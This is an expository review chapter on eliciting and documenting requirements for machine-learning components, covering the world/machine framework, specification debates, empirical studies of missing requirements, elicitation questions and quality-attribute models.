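# Requirements for machine-learning components: eliciting them from the system context and documenting them for testing

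## What a requirement on a learned component is

In software engineering, requirements engineering is the work of finding out what a system has to do and writing it down so that others can build and test it. A growing share of software contains machine-learning models, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Developers usually judge a model by its score on held-out data, which are labelled examples they kept out of training. But whether the model is good enough for its job also depends on the product around it, and the score may reflect very little of that.

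Christian Kästner's *From Models to Systems*, a chapter of the textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), describes how the hotel-reservation site Booking.com used models that predict customers' travel preferences to guide its hotel suggestions. More accurate models did not reliably raise sales, and in some cases sales fell. The team was not sure why, but one guess was that customers found the suggestions creepy because they seemed to be based on travel plans the customers had never shared. An accuracy score does not include a limit on how much a website should appear to know about its customers, so if that limit mattered, somebody had to state it as a separate requirement.

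A requirement is a statement of something that stakeholders (the people who use, pay for, run or are affected by a system) want to be true once the system is running. Elicitation is the work of finding out what the requirements are, including those that nobody mentions unprompted. A functional requirement is something the software should do, such as calling for help after a fall. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) defines a quality attribute as a measurable or testable property that indicates how well a component satisfies its system's needs beyond its basic function. Examples include response time, robustness and fairness.

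A specification describes what software must do in terms of its inputs and outputs. Verification checks an implementation against the specification, and validation checks whether the specification or the finished software meets the customer's need. Kästner gives the example of a function that returns the day after a given date. It can pass every test against a specification for the Gregorian calendar and still be useless to a customer who wanted the Hebrew calendar.

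### The world and the machine

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out the relation between requirements and specifications in a series of papers in the 1990s. By Zave's account, the framework matured in their 1997 article "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". It starts from the idea that requirements are about the world. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) calls the relevant part of the world the "environment" and the programmed computer the "machine". For example, the buyer of a lift wants the car to come when someone presses the button, and can state this requirement without mentioning the machine.

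The machine interacts with the environment at only a few points. Jackson's lift controller can switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor, but it has no access to the car's position. The sensors and motor are related to that position by facts that hold whatever the machine does. The sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. So a program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, even though the car's position is not one of its inputs.

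The general relation is

D, S ⊨ R

where R is the requirement, S the specification of the machine, and D the environment assumptions (Jackson writes E, and Kästner ASM). If the world is as D describes it and the machine behaves as S describes, then R follows. Jackson insists that this is an entailment and not an implication. The sentence "D and S imply R" would be one more claim about the world, whereas the purpose of the formula is that R follows from D and S with no further knowledge. There is a practical test in this. If a reader needs some extra fact to get from the specification to the requirement, that fact is missing from D.

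Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, gave three rules that a requirement must follow to serve as a specification. It must mention only events and states that the machine shares with the environment, constrain only what the machine controls, and state conditions only about the past. Their example is a turnstile at a zoo. "Nobody enters without paying" breaks the first rule because the turnstile signals coins and pushes on the barrier to the machine, but not entries. To derive a specification that a programmer can implement, the developers need two facts about the domain (D), that visitors cannot enter without pushing and that a locked barrier does not move.

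A machine can satisfy S and still fail to meet R if D is false. Kästner's example in *Gathering Requirements*, another chapter of the textbook, is Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran the runway in Warsaw in 1993. The software had to keep the thrust reversers off in flight. It could not directly sense whether the plane was flying, so the designers assumed that a plane is on the ground if each landing gear carries at least 6.3 tons or the wheels turn faster than 72 knots. In rain and strong wind, the wheels aquaplaned and one gear carried too little weight, so the software blocked the reversers for several seconds, as specified. Strictly speaking, the plane met the requirement as Kästner gives it, to keep the reversers off in the air, but not its unstated other half, that the pilot can use them on the ground.

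The same thing happens to learned components, with less drama. Kästner's running example is a smartwatch that detects falls. With a few numbers invented for the purpose, it comes out like this:

- R: a wearer who falls and needs help gets it, at least 95% of the time.
- D: customers' falls produce the same wrist movements as the recorded falls, which come from one network of senior homes; wearers keep the watch on; responders answer calls.
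- S: the component reports at least 95% of falls of the recorded sort, and the watch then places a call after 30 seconds unless the wearer cancels it.

Now suppose that many customers have plush carpets, which the senior homes did not have, and that the component catches only 60% of falls on carpet. If half of all falls happen on carpet, it catches 77.5% overall, and more than one fall in five goes unanswered. The component still meets S, so a tester who works from S alone, with recordings from the senior homes, will find nothing wrong.

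*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible repairs by whether they change S, R or D. The developers can change S, here by training on falls on carpet, change R to promise less, or rewrite D to state explicitly where the product works. All three repairs restore the entailment, but only changing S helps someone who falls on carpet.

Jackson points out that D has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, and that people's habits are notoriously hard to predict. After enough false alarms, some wearers will take the watch off to do the gardening. The assumption that wearers keep the watch on may have been true when someone wrote it and become false because of the product.

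### Where the component begins and ends

Jackson notes that "machine" and "environment" are relative terms. For the developers of an operating system's kernel, the other programs on the same computer are part of the environment. By the same reasoning, the developers of a learned component should treat the camera, the braking controller and the user interface as part of its environment, and include what they believe about each in D.

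That makes it important to say where the component stops. The trained model is the innermost part, which takes numbers as input and produces numbers as output. Lewis and colleagues define the ML component as the model together with the data pipeline that turns incoming data into model inputs and, where needed, post-processing code that converts the outputs into the format other software expects. The ML-enabled system is the whole product, including the upstream software and sensors that supply data, the downstream software that acts on the outputs, and a monitoring component that raises an alert when, for example, incoming data drift away from the training data.

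Both data and constraints cross this boundary. In a transcription service, Kästner writes, the interface designers may want a confidence score for every word, and the operators may limit the memory and time that each prediction takes. These are system-derived requirements, which follow from the needs of the surrounding system and can't be discovered by studying the training data. The model also constrains the rest of the system. Its accuracy determines how much checking the interface must leave to people, and its running cost limits how low the price can be.

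Whether a property belongs to the component or to the whole system is not always obvious. Lewis and colleagues collected 163 quality attributes from three standards and two earlier studies and merged them into 80 groups. They judged that 65 of the groups apply to the system but put requirements on the component, that 44 can be tested on the component itself (most of these are among the 65), and that 10 make sense only for the whole system. Before discussion, the sorters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of their examples is co-existence, the ability of a product to share a computer with other products without harming them. It cannot be tested on a component in isolation, but it can still set a limit on computing time or memory for the component's developers to meet.

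Some requirements should not be assigned to the model. Kästner uses Geoff Hulten's example of a smart toaster whose model chooses the toasting time. Better training data will reduce burnt toast, but no amount of it can guarantee that the toaster never starts a fire. A thermal fuse protects against fire whatever the model does, because it cuts the power when it overheats. More generally, Kästner advises treating every model as an unreliable function and designing the rest of the system accordingly.

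### What changes when the behaviour is learned

The specification of a function that returns the next day's date defines the correct output for every input. One wrong date is a bug, and nobody would accept a function that is correct for only 99% of dates. No such specification exists for a model that looks for cancer in radiology images, which is why people use machine learning for that task.

In Jackson and Zave's terms, the world and the machine share pixels but not tumours. Deriving a specification in the classical way would require D to state which patterns of pixels go with tumours. Nobody can write that down, so labelled examples stand in for that part of D.

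Labelled examples can only partly replace a specification, because somebody has to decide what the labels mean. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and cite evidence that rules capture such human categories only in part. Somebody must decide, for example, whether a person on a scooter or in a wheelchair counts. Jackson had the same problem with "flight" in airline software, where it was unclear whether a cancelled flight was still a flight. The remedy was to write down, for each basic term, how to recognise an instance in the world. For a learned component, the equivalent document is the labelling guide, and gaps in it pass unnoticed into the data.

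Conformance also means something different for a learned component. A requirement such as "finds at least 95% of cancers" is about a population of images, so a single missed tumour does not show that the model fails it. Only a sample from that population can provide evidence for or against conformance. The later section on testing covers the sample size and margin. Kästner adds that randomness is not the reason a sample is needed. Most models return the same output each time for the same input, so repeating a test on the same image teaches the tester nothing.

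The choice of rate in the requirement also matters. If one patient in 2,000 has cancer, a program that always outputs "no cancer" is right 99.95% of the time but misses every case. The usual measures are therefore recall, the share of real cases that the model finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are right. The right balance between them depends on the consequences of misses and false alarms, which arise outside the model.

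### Whether a learned model can have a specification

Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as a specification. The question dates back to at least 2016, when *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* asked what the specification of a learned module would be, since formal verification cannot start without one.

Kästner argues that a learned model has no specification, and that developers should stop speaking of "correct" models and "model bugs". A model fits its purpose well or badly, and judging the fit is validation, since there is nothing to verify against. Kästner therefore sees machine learning as closer to requirements engineering than to programming. A learning algorithm generalises from data to a model, much as a requirements engineer interviews people and generalises from what they say to a specification. On this view the model takes the place of the specification,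 and the coding step that follows, wrapping the model in a running service, is mostly automatic. Asking whether the training data are representative is then like asking whether the engineer talked to all the right people. Kästner concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because people can read a specification but mostly cannot read a model.

The analogy usefully directs attention to the data, but it is less help to an evaluator, because a model that is its own specification conforms to it trivially. Salay and Czarnecki call the training set "not an adequate substitute for a specification", because a specification may cover infinitely many cases and a training set covers only those it contains. Training doesn't verify the model either, because it fits the model to those same examples. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), by contrast, treats the dataset as part of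 the system's specification, which must therefore meet the standards for one, such as correctness, consistency and completeness. The two positions may not conflict much, because if a dataset has to be complete, someone must say what it should cover, and that statement is an ordinary written specification.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much a missing specification limits verification and testing. They went through the methods for both in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the methods remain usable (50% for verification, 52% for testing). With a specification but a model that nobody can interpret, the figures are 26% for verification and 97% for testing. The scores rest on the two researchers' own judgement of which methods apply, but a missing specification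 still looks like a much bigger problem for testers than an opaque model.

By contrast, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) argue in *Machine Learning with Requirements* that developers often know important requirements before they collect any data, and neglect them. They trained models on UK Biobank records to predict a patient's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk over a longer period cannot be lower than over a shorter one. The neural networks and the XGBoost models (a popular method based on decision trees) broke that rule at least once for over 99% of patients. Logistic regression and random forests did so for about 20%. The count includes any dip, however small, and the team trained a separate model for each period, so nothing in the training tied the predictions together. They grant that the direct harm in this example is probably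 limited. Their other example is harder to dismiss. They checked six models for labelling road scenes against 243 logical rules, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. At least 89% of the predictions broke at least one rule, whatever confidence threshold the researchers chose.

Rules of this sort exclude some wrong outputs without defining the right one, and Kästner accepts them as "partial specifications". For example, a cancer model f should make the same prediction for an image x after someone crops the scanner's label out of the corner, or f(x) = f(crop(x)). A tester can check that without knowing whether the patient has cancer. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) likewise recommends relaxing the demand for a complete specification for perception tasks and asking for partial specifications where possible.

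Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that a formal specification is impossible for a task like finding stop signs in images, but proposes that the measures, their acceptable values and the facts about the context that justify those values together make up a specification. In Berry's example, a model searches 1,000 images, 200 of which contain stop signs. It returns 400 images, of which 190 are correct, so recall is 95% and precision is 47.5%. If the purpose is to assemble training data, the low precision does little harm, since a person can weed out the mistakes by checking 400 images instead of 1,000. In a self-driving car nobody has time to check, and a car that brakes for signs that are not there risks being hit from behind. A model with the same scores is therefore acceptable in the first context and dangerous in the second. Berry suggests basing the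 thresholds on human performance on the same task. The final decision is left to engineering judgement, which is a weakness because the specification does not settle whether to accept a model that just misses one threshold.

These writers disagree only about accuracy. None of them claims that anyone can write the full input-output rule for a perception task, and a tester can time Kästner's fall detector to verify that it answers in under 100 milliseconds, as with any other software. On accuracy, Berry's reading is more useful to whoever has to test the model. Once someone has written down a rate, a population and a reason, checking the model against the rate is verification. Checking whether the rate and population were the right ones is validation, and Kästner is correct that this can't be determined from a test score.

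This compromise works least well for security. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products, a claim can be a list, such as the supported encryption methods and key sizes, and the tester checks each item. *SoK* (2026), a study of how such evaluations fail, finds it unclear what a requirement on a classifier should assert, because people discover the characteristic failures of learned components rather than specifying them in advance. Error rates help little, because a rate is defined over a population of inputs and an attacker can choose inputs from outside it.

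## Why requirements for learned models are missing or weak

To test a model the way Berry proposes, an evaluator needs a written record of a rate, a population and a reason for both. Researchers who study development teams rarely find such a record. They are less sure whether the requirements never existed or nobody collected them.

### A classifier without a definition of success

Since 2023, Brazilians have submitted over 60,000 proposals to their government's online participation platform, more than agency staff can read. A publicly funded team built a classifier to sort the proposals by theme so that officials could report on them and reply. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs what people expected of the classifier between January 2025 and March 2026.

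The project had no specification, so the researchers collected 43 items that the team had produced, such as code commits, slides and meeting notes, and searched them for any condition on which the classifier's acceptance, integration or use depended. After merging duplicates, they had 95 conditions.

| Kind of requirement or criterion | Found | Written down |
|---|---|---|
| What the software must do | 21 | 13 |
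| Qualities and constraints | 12 | 6 |
| When to accept an output or a delivery | 23 | 13 |
| How to assess the solution | 22 | 6 |
| What would make the project worthwhile | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 95 | 38 |

An item counted as "written down" if it appeared explicitly in a meeting note or an entry in the team's task tracker. The researchers inferred the other 57. They then found 21 more by interviewing six people from the project. Counting those would lower the written share from 40% to about a third.

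The biggest gap in the requirements was the list of themes. The team began with topic modelling, which groups similar texts without a list of categories, and no requirement specified whose categories the result should match. A category dictionary then passed among the government body that had requested the platform, the developers and the moderators. According to the project's coordinator, when the dictionary looked nearly finished, the response was "that's not at all what I want, from a business point of view."

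The team turned to a taxonomy that federal agencies already used, the Controlled Vocabulary of Electronic Government. The requesting body's director recalled suggesting it only as the best one available, and criticised it for using the administration's language and not the citizens'. Having an official list of labels for the proposals helped push the project towards supervised learning, where developers can score a model against labels. The list therefore defined what counted as a correct answer, although it was chosen because it was available, and the study found no sign that anyone checked it with the people who write the proposals.

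The team discovered other requirements when it integrated the model with the rest of the system. The product's software expected three categories, each with its own score, but received one category with three scores. The team had also developed the model on graphics processors (GPUs) in its lab, but the state-owned company that hosts the platform had none in production, so the model had to run on ordinary processors. Both requirements would have been easy to write down in advance, and the company presumably already knew what hardware it had.

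Nobody set a threshold for accepting the results. One interviewee had expected "a high hit rate" but admitted that the team never defined it. Domain experts looked at a sample and found it "still very far off", without saying how far off would be acceptable. The researchers found no evidence that the supervised classifier reached production, or that anyone evaluated whether it was useful.

The first author, an engineer on the team, conducted all the interviews and did most of the analysis. This gave the study access that outsiders seldom get, but it also meant people were describing the project's failings to a colleague. Different researchers might have counted 70 items or 120. The 43 items include almost nothing from the government's side, so success criteria could exist in files the researchers never had. That seems unlikely, because the classifier was the developers' own idea and was not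 in the official work plan.

### What a prototype leaves to the person running it

Data scientists usually build a first version of a model in a computational notebook, an interactive document that runs code in small blocks and shows the result under each one. In *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), Shome, Cruz and colleagues asked 13 practitioners what has to change before such a prototype can run in a product. The paper identifies 23 kinds of engineering change, many of which replaced something a person had been doing by eye.

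Someone working in a notebook would stop on seeing that half the values in a column are missing, but an automated pipeline carries on unless somebody has written a check. That check needs a threshold for how much missing data is too much. One participant's team made its pipeline halt when data failed such a check, because a wrong figure in a business report was worse than no figure. Another allowed only shallow decision trees so that predictions would arrive quickly enough. Some wrote code that falls back to a CPU when it finds no GPU, which suggests that the Brazilian team's surprise was not unusual.

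Shome and colleagues call this postponed work "oversight debt" and treat it as an engineering burden. The debt also includes unwritten requirements, because writing an automated check means stating a limit that was previously left to someone's judgement. They leave open whether coding agents could take over the work. An agent can write the check, but the right limit on missing data depends on what the business report is for. The study can't be used to estimate how common any of this is, because the researchers recruited through their own networks and social media, and all 13 participants were in Europe.

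### The same complaint in earlier studies

*Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) gives the best idea of how widespread the problem is. It reports on a survey from early 2022, with complete responses from 188 practitioners in 25 countries. Respondents could select several formats their projects used to document requirements, and 37% selected notebooks, 36% user stories (short notes on what a user wants and why) and 30% requirements lists. About 17% said that their projects did not document requirements at all, and 11% that their projects had ignored qualities beyond basic function. Asked how they had elicited requirements, a few wrote in answers such as "invented" and "wishful thinking".

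The paper's margins of error are much too narrow. Its 95% interval for notebooks, 37.1% to 37.6%, only measures how precisely the average of 1,000 computer-generated resamples is known. With 171 people answering the question, the usual margin is about seven percentage points either way. Notebooks and user stories are therefore effectively tied, and the share of respondents who document nothing could plausibly be from 11% to 23%. These wider margins also assume a random sample, but the researchers recruited respondents through partner companies and social media.

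*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Shurui Zhou, Lewis and Kästner, 2021) draws on interviews with 45 practitioners in 28 organisations to show which requirements were missing. The requirements that reached the people training the model mostly concerned accuracy, along with data security and privacy. Three interviewees mentioned a limit on response time and one a limit on memory. Two had received a fairness requirement, while nine said fairness was not yet a concern for them. The researchers interviewed no clients and few managers, so the findings largely reflect the developers' view. Ten interviewees later commented on a draft, and all broadly agreed with it.

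The complaint goes back at least to *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019), which reports interviews with four data scientists, two in research and two in industry. It found that data scientists were making decisions that should rest on an understanding of the business, such as which data to exclude and what to optimise. Four interviews are too few to establish a trend, but the larger studies have mostly repeated the finding.

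### How requirements go missing

Often somebody knows what the product needs, but the people training the model never hear it. Nahar and Lewis describe a model team that was working on an existing product but did not know which domain the model was meant for, and so could not decide which data were in scope. *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (Busquim, Villamizar and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with four developers of a system that proposes settlements for legal disputes in Rio de Janeiro. The team documented the initial design well and even used old minutes to prove what it had decided, but it did not document later changes. A software engineer said that "we discovered them as system components stopped working." A participant in the prototype study described a team that, to save time, deliberately did not tell operations staff about development decisions.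 A change to a database query then nearly cost millions of euros.

The gaps are worst for information about data. Disagreements over training data were the most common problem in the 45 interviews, and in most of the organisations the model's developers did not collect or own the data. Many had no clear information about what the model would receive in production, so they could not check whether the training data resembled it. Models that looked good in development then failed in use. Teams mostly stated their expectations about data verbally, even when they were paying an outside company to label it. In one case, several labelling companies worked from the same unclear specification and disagreed widely.

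These are gaps in D, the environment assumptions described in the previous section. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees described a client whose staff entered data with the company's incentive system in mind, because managers also used the data to monitor them. The model seemed to perform well during development but was useless once deployed. Many teams would be slow to notice such a failure. In *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, the fuller report on the 2022 survey, Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024) report that under 40% of deployed models are monitored.

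Clients and managers may also make impossible or vague requests because they cannot judge what a model can do. A project manager in the 45 interviews wanted to promise a product with no false positives, and another team received a spreadsheet with only 50 rows to train on. Early requirements in the Rio project were as vague as "the model needs to be fast". In the survey, 67% of respondents named managing customers' expectations as one of the hardest parts of defining requirements, while 57% named aligning requirements with the data.

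An industry data scientist told Vogelsang and Borg that customers do not understand the usual performance measures, and preferred to report lift, which is the precision of the model divided by the precision of picking at random. Suppose a model looks for women between 20 and 40, who make up 15% of a population, and 60% of its picks are right. To a client, that may sound like a model that is wrong 40% of the time. Random picks would be right 15% of the time, so the lift is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4. This shows that the model has learned something, but not whether 60% precision is enough, which depends on the consequences of a wrong pick.

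The people who elicit requirements for learned models tend to have no training in doing so. Among survey respondents, 56% said that project leaders handled requirements, 55% said data scientists, and 11% said requirements engineers. Nahar and Lewis point out that data science courses concentrate on statistics and modelling, typically with a fixed dataset and no product to build. Model teams in their interviews usually did not feel responsible for testing response time, memory use or fairness, since nobody had given them requirements for these. The product side often did not know what to ask for. The two sides can also agree on a requirement for good performance and mean different things, because "performance" means accuracy to many data scientists and response time to many software engineers.

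In the Rio project, data scientists had to learn the legal procedures and elicit the requirements themselves, and one of them said that someone else could have done the survey and handed over the results. It would therefore be unfair to blame missing or weak requirements on data scientists' indifference.

Some models are built before there is a product to take requirements from. In 13 of the 28 organisations, developers built the model first and a product around it later. Another 13 added a model to a product, usually an existing one, and two worked on both in parallel. The Brazilian classifier also started without a defined use. The developers proposed it, and the requesting body, in its director's words, "just gave the OK". Customers of one model-first team were fairly happy with the predictions but not with how the system looked and worked, which nobody had asked them about.

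Starting with the model can be reasonable, because some early modelling is often the only way to learn what is feasible. Shome and colleagues note that teams abandon many prototypes, so careful engineering at that stage may be wasted. Careful requirements may be wasted for the same reason. Problems start when a team keeps a prototype and nobody goes back to ask what it is for. The two organisations that worked in parallel reported fewer problems, because data scientists could rule out unrealistic requirements early, but two organisations are limited evidence.

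Finally, people may not know what they want from a model until they see what it produces. During a research interview, the Brazilian director looked at a table of classified proposals and asked whether the system accepted only one tag for each. The director had said that almost every proposal involves several policies and that the project had discussed multiple labels before, but raised the objection again only after seeing concrete output. In the Rio project, the team first wanted the most flexible model possible and learned in later meetings that the client would prefer a predictable one.

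*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people who graded language model outputs changed their criteria as they graded, which it calls "criteria drift". If criteria develop this way, early interviews cannot produce a complete list, however many are held. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) observed similar shifts, even among evaluators who had set out criteria from their own field beforehand, but questioned whether all the shifts were genuine. Some new criteria may just be reactions to quirks of the particular outputs being graded. An evaluator can guard against that by applying the revised criteria to outputs that nobody saw during the revision.

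Developers cannot always wait for the outputs, either. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees complained that European privacy law requires developers to state, before they build a model, which personal data it needs. At that stage, a data scientist might know that about 20 of 100 available attributes will matter, but not which 20.

Requirements also go out of date. In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), an analysis of sixteen interview transcripts, practitioners described requirements that kept shifting as models, sensors and regulations changed.

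### Absent or scattered

The usual reading of this evidence is that data scientists receive few requirements because few exist. Ferreira and colleagues argue that in their case the requirements did exist but were spread across task trackers, notebooks, slides and people's heads. Someone has to work out absent requirements with stakeholders, whereas scattered ones need to be collected, and it would help to record each one when it appears. Ferreira and colleagues suggest adding a "requirement revealed" field to experiment reports. Existing documents such as model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a trained model, may be another source of requirements, though *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) found redundancy and uneven detail in them.

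The surveys asked about documentation, so they cannot show whether requirements were missing or only scattered. A project among the 17% that documented nothing may have had a small team that agreed on the requirements without writing them down. The Brazilian study provides more evidence, but its method favours the scattered reading because it counts any condition that eventually mattered as a requirement. For example, when the team found that it had no GPUs, running on ordinary processors was counted as a requirement that had existed from the start.

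Both readings are probably right, but about different requirements. Somebody already knew or had settled what hardware the data centre had and what output format the product expected, so a few questions to the right people would have uncovered both. But nobody had chosen an acceptable hit rate, so there was none to uncover. The same seems mostly true of fairness, judging by the nine interviewees who said it was not yet a concern. In Brazil, too, the researchers found no real discussion of whether the classifier worked equally well for different groups of citizens, although their interview guide did not ask about it.

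An evaluator who arrives at a project with no specification can recover scattered requirements by reading the task tracker and talking to whoever runs the servers. But if a threshold was never set, somebody with the authority to accept the product has to choose it. If the evaluator infers the threshold from the code and past results instead, they are likely to write down what the model already does, so the model will pass.

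How much harm these gaps do is less clear. Respondents to Kalinowski and colleagues' survey blamed failed projects on poor understanding of the problem, badly managed expectations and poor data, but these are the opinions of people who worked on those projects. Even the failure rate is uncertain. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning-Based AI Systems* (Martins, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a review of nine earlier reviews, repeats a figure that 87% of machine-learning projects never reach production, while the survey respondents' counts imply about 55%. None of the studies described here compared projects that wrote their requirements down with similar projects that did not.

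## Eliciting requirements with the people who know the system

Interviews work well for facts that people already know, such as what hardware a data centre has. Stakeholders usually need something to react to, such as a sample of outputs, before they can settle on an acceptable error rate, because they may not know what they will tolerate until they see some errors.

### Who to ask

In *Gathering Requirements*, Kästner advises starting a project by listing everyone the product might affect, including people who have no say in its design. For the smartwatch that detects falls, the list includes emergency responders. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that each watch raises one false alarm a month and that wearers cancel nine out of ten before the watch places a call. Each wearer then causes about one mistaken call a year, which may seem acceptable given the protection. But with 100,000 watches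 in use, the responders receive more than 300 mistaken calls a day. Anyone who interviewed only wearers could easily set a limit on false alarms that is too high for the responders to handle.

*Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) lists six roles that should take part. Business owners supply the goal and the budget. Domain experts know what the labels mean and which cases are difficult. Designers decide where and how often the output appears, software engineers know what the surrounding programs need, and data scientists know what the data can support. A requirements engineer, or someone acting as one, runs the discussion. The list should also include end users and the staff who run the servers. For example, only the hosting company could have told the Brazilian team that its servers had no graphics processors.

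These people can be interviewed separately. *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (2026), which reports on the replacement of an old software system, describes interviews with broad, open questions and a different guide for each group. But meetings that settle trade-offs need a domain expert, a data scientist and the person who can accept the product together. Otherwise someone may promise what the data cannot support, or nobody present may be able to decide how much accuracy the product could give up to halve the response time.

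Interviewers should first read existing material, such as relevant laws, complaints about the current system and reviews of rival products, so they can use the interviews to learn what nobody has written down. Watching people at work can reveal steps they wouldn't think to mention. When designers can't reach a group of users, they sometimes invent a persona, a detailed imaginary user such as an elderly immigrant who dislikes technology and speaks little English. A persona can remind the team that such users exist, but it reflects only what the team already believes about them.

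### What to ask, and in what order

The questions below come partly from Kästner and from Villamizar and colleagues, and partly from the failures in the previous section.

| Subject | Questions | Who can answer | What to write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Present practice | Who does this job today, and how? How often do they get it wrong, and who notices? What happens if nobody builds the model? | Users, domain experts | Error rate, time and cost of the present method |
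| 2. Use of the output | Who or what acts on each output, and how soon? Does it trigger an action or advise a person? Can that person see that it is wrong? | Users, designers | The decision, who makes it and how long they have |
| 3. Errors | What happens after a miss? After a false alarm? Who bears the harm, and can anyone undo it? How many false alarms would make people ignore the output? | Domain experts, everyone affected | The harm of each kind of error and the worst tolerable rate |
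| 4. Upstream | Where do the inputs come from? Who can change them, and would they warn anyone? Which people or situations do the data leave out? | Data owners, engineers | Environment assumptions, each with someone who can confirm it |
| 5. Downstream | What format does the next program expect? What should it receive when the component fails or is unsure? | Engineers | The format, one example output and the fallback |
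| 6. Hardware | Which machine will run the component? What else runs on it? How much memory, power and network capacity is free at the busiest hour? | Operations staff | Limits on time, memory and energy, for a named machine |
| 7. Acceptance | Who decides whether the results are good enough, and on what evidence? What would make them withdraw the product? | Business owner | A name, and a threshold or the words "not yet set" |

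The first rows leave out the model because people who start with the technology tend to stay focused on it. In Kästner's example of the alert that the watch sends to emergency responders, engineers tend to think first of the information they have, and only later, if at all, of what a responder needs to know. Starting with current practice also gives the team a baseline for later measurements. For example, a watch that misses one fall in ten looks like an improvement on a phone call every evening, but not on a nurse in the room.

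The hazard analysis in the next section uses the answers to the third row. Many of these answers will be guesses, so the notes should record who gave each answer and whether it was a guess. "Responders will come when the watch calls" is an environment assumption, and somebody has to check it with the responders, who may want a contract before they respond to automated calls.

Some answers will conflict. For example, one wearer wants the watch to call for help immediately, and another wants a chance to stop the call. The team can side with one of them, find a compromise (call after 30 seconds unless the wearer cancels) or let each wearer choose. Kästner notes that whoever pays for the development usually makes the final decision. The team should record the decision and the reason for it, for instance on the negotiation card described in a later section, so that new team members can judge whether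 the reason still holds.

### Qualities that nobody brings up

Few people will mention unprompted that a model should give the same answer twice or fit into a certain amount of memory, so a checklist helps. ISO/IEC 25010, a widely used international standard, lists the qualities of a software product, and ISO/IEC 25059 adapts the 2011 edition to AI systems. Lewis and colleagues found ISO/IEC 25059 awkward for model developers because it mixes properties of a whole system with properties of its learned component.

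Their own quality model lists only attributes that a developer can test on the component. They started with 163 attributes from the two standards, a third standard on quality in use (ISO/IEC 25019), a framework from Booking.com and an academic study of practitioners. They sorted these into 80 groups, kept the 44 testable ones, and reduced them to 35 attributes by rewriting the definitions. They then dropped trustworthiness, which they considered a mixture of other attributes, and after further discussion had 30 attributes in seven categories.

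| Category | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Behaviour analysis | Analysability, monitorability, testability, understandability |
| Confidence | Explainability, functional correctness, interpretability |
| Consistency | Repeatability (same input, equivalent output), reproducibility (similar training data, equivalent model) |
| Continued operation | Deployability, resilience, reliability, resource utilisation, robustness, time behaviour |
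| Maintenance and evolution | Domain adaptability, maintainability, modifiability, portability, replaceability, retrainability, reusability |
| Responsible AI | Compliance, fairness, inclusivity, and consideration of economic, health and safety, and societal and ethical risk |
| Security and privacy | Privacy, resistance (to malicious use) |

The test that Lewis and colleagues used for sorting is also useful in a meeting. When a stakeholder names a quality, the team can ask three questions:

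- Can a developer test it on the component alone?
- Does it belong to the system but place requirements on the component?
- Can only a test of the whole system show whether it holds?

The answer to both of the first two questions can be yes, as it was for 40 of the 80 groups. Latency, which the quality model covers under time behaviour, is an example. The limit depends on the whole system, because that is what users wait for. If a warning has to reach a driver within 300 milliseconds and the camera and display use 180, the component has 120 left. A developer can time the component alone, provided the test runs on the hardware the product will use.

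For co-existence with other programs on the same computer, the answer to the first question is no and the answer to the other two is yes. The component's developer can test it against limits on memory and processor time, but somebody still has to test the finished watch with its other apps running, because programs that each stay within their limits can still interfere with one another.

Scalability is harder to classify. Lewis and colleagues unanimously agreed that it is primarily a system property and removed it from their quality model early, since a test with many simultaneous users mostly tests the servers. But practitioners in their survey often named it, and it came up again when the researchers asked what the model lacked. The researchers responded that the component contributes through time behaviour and deployability, because a fast component that is easy to install on more machines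 is easier to scale. Scalability is therefore, like co-existence, a system property that places requirements on the component.

This shows a gap in the quality model when it is used to elicit requirements. By the published counts, 25 groups place requirements on the component but cannot be tested there, and the final list of 30 leaves them out. Nothing on that list therefore prompts a team to ask what else runs on the machine.

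Habibullah, Garcia Diaz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scoping of Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems* that maintainability may mean one thing for a training dataset and another for the code that uses the model. A requirement that a component be maintainable should therefore state which part of the component it covers.

### What practitioners test and value

Lewis and colleagues surveyed 22 invited practitioners in August and September 2025. About half had no knowledge of quality attributes or had only read about them. They gave 128 answers to an open question about which properties they test. Accuracy and similar measures made up about 19% of the answers. Latency, bias and "inference quality" made up about 6% each, and most other properties came up only once or twice. The question asked what people test "or should" test, so the answers mix what practitioners do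 with what they think they should do, and actual testing may well cover fewer properties.

The practitioners also rated the 30 attributes for importance and for how hard they are to test:

| Rating | Five attributes at that end of the scale |
|---|---|
| Most important | Reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness, robustness |
| Least important | Domain adaptability, portability, replaceability, reusability, explainability |
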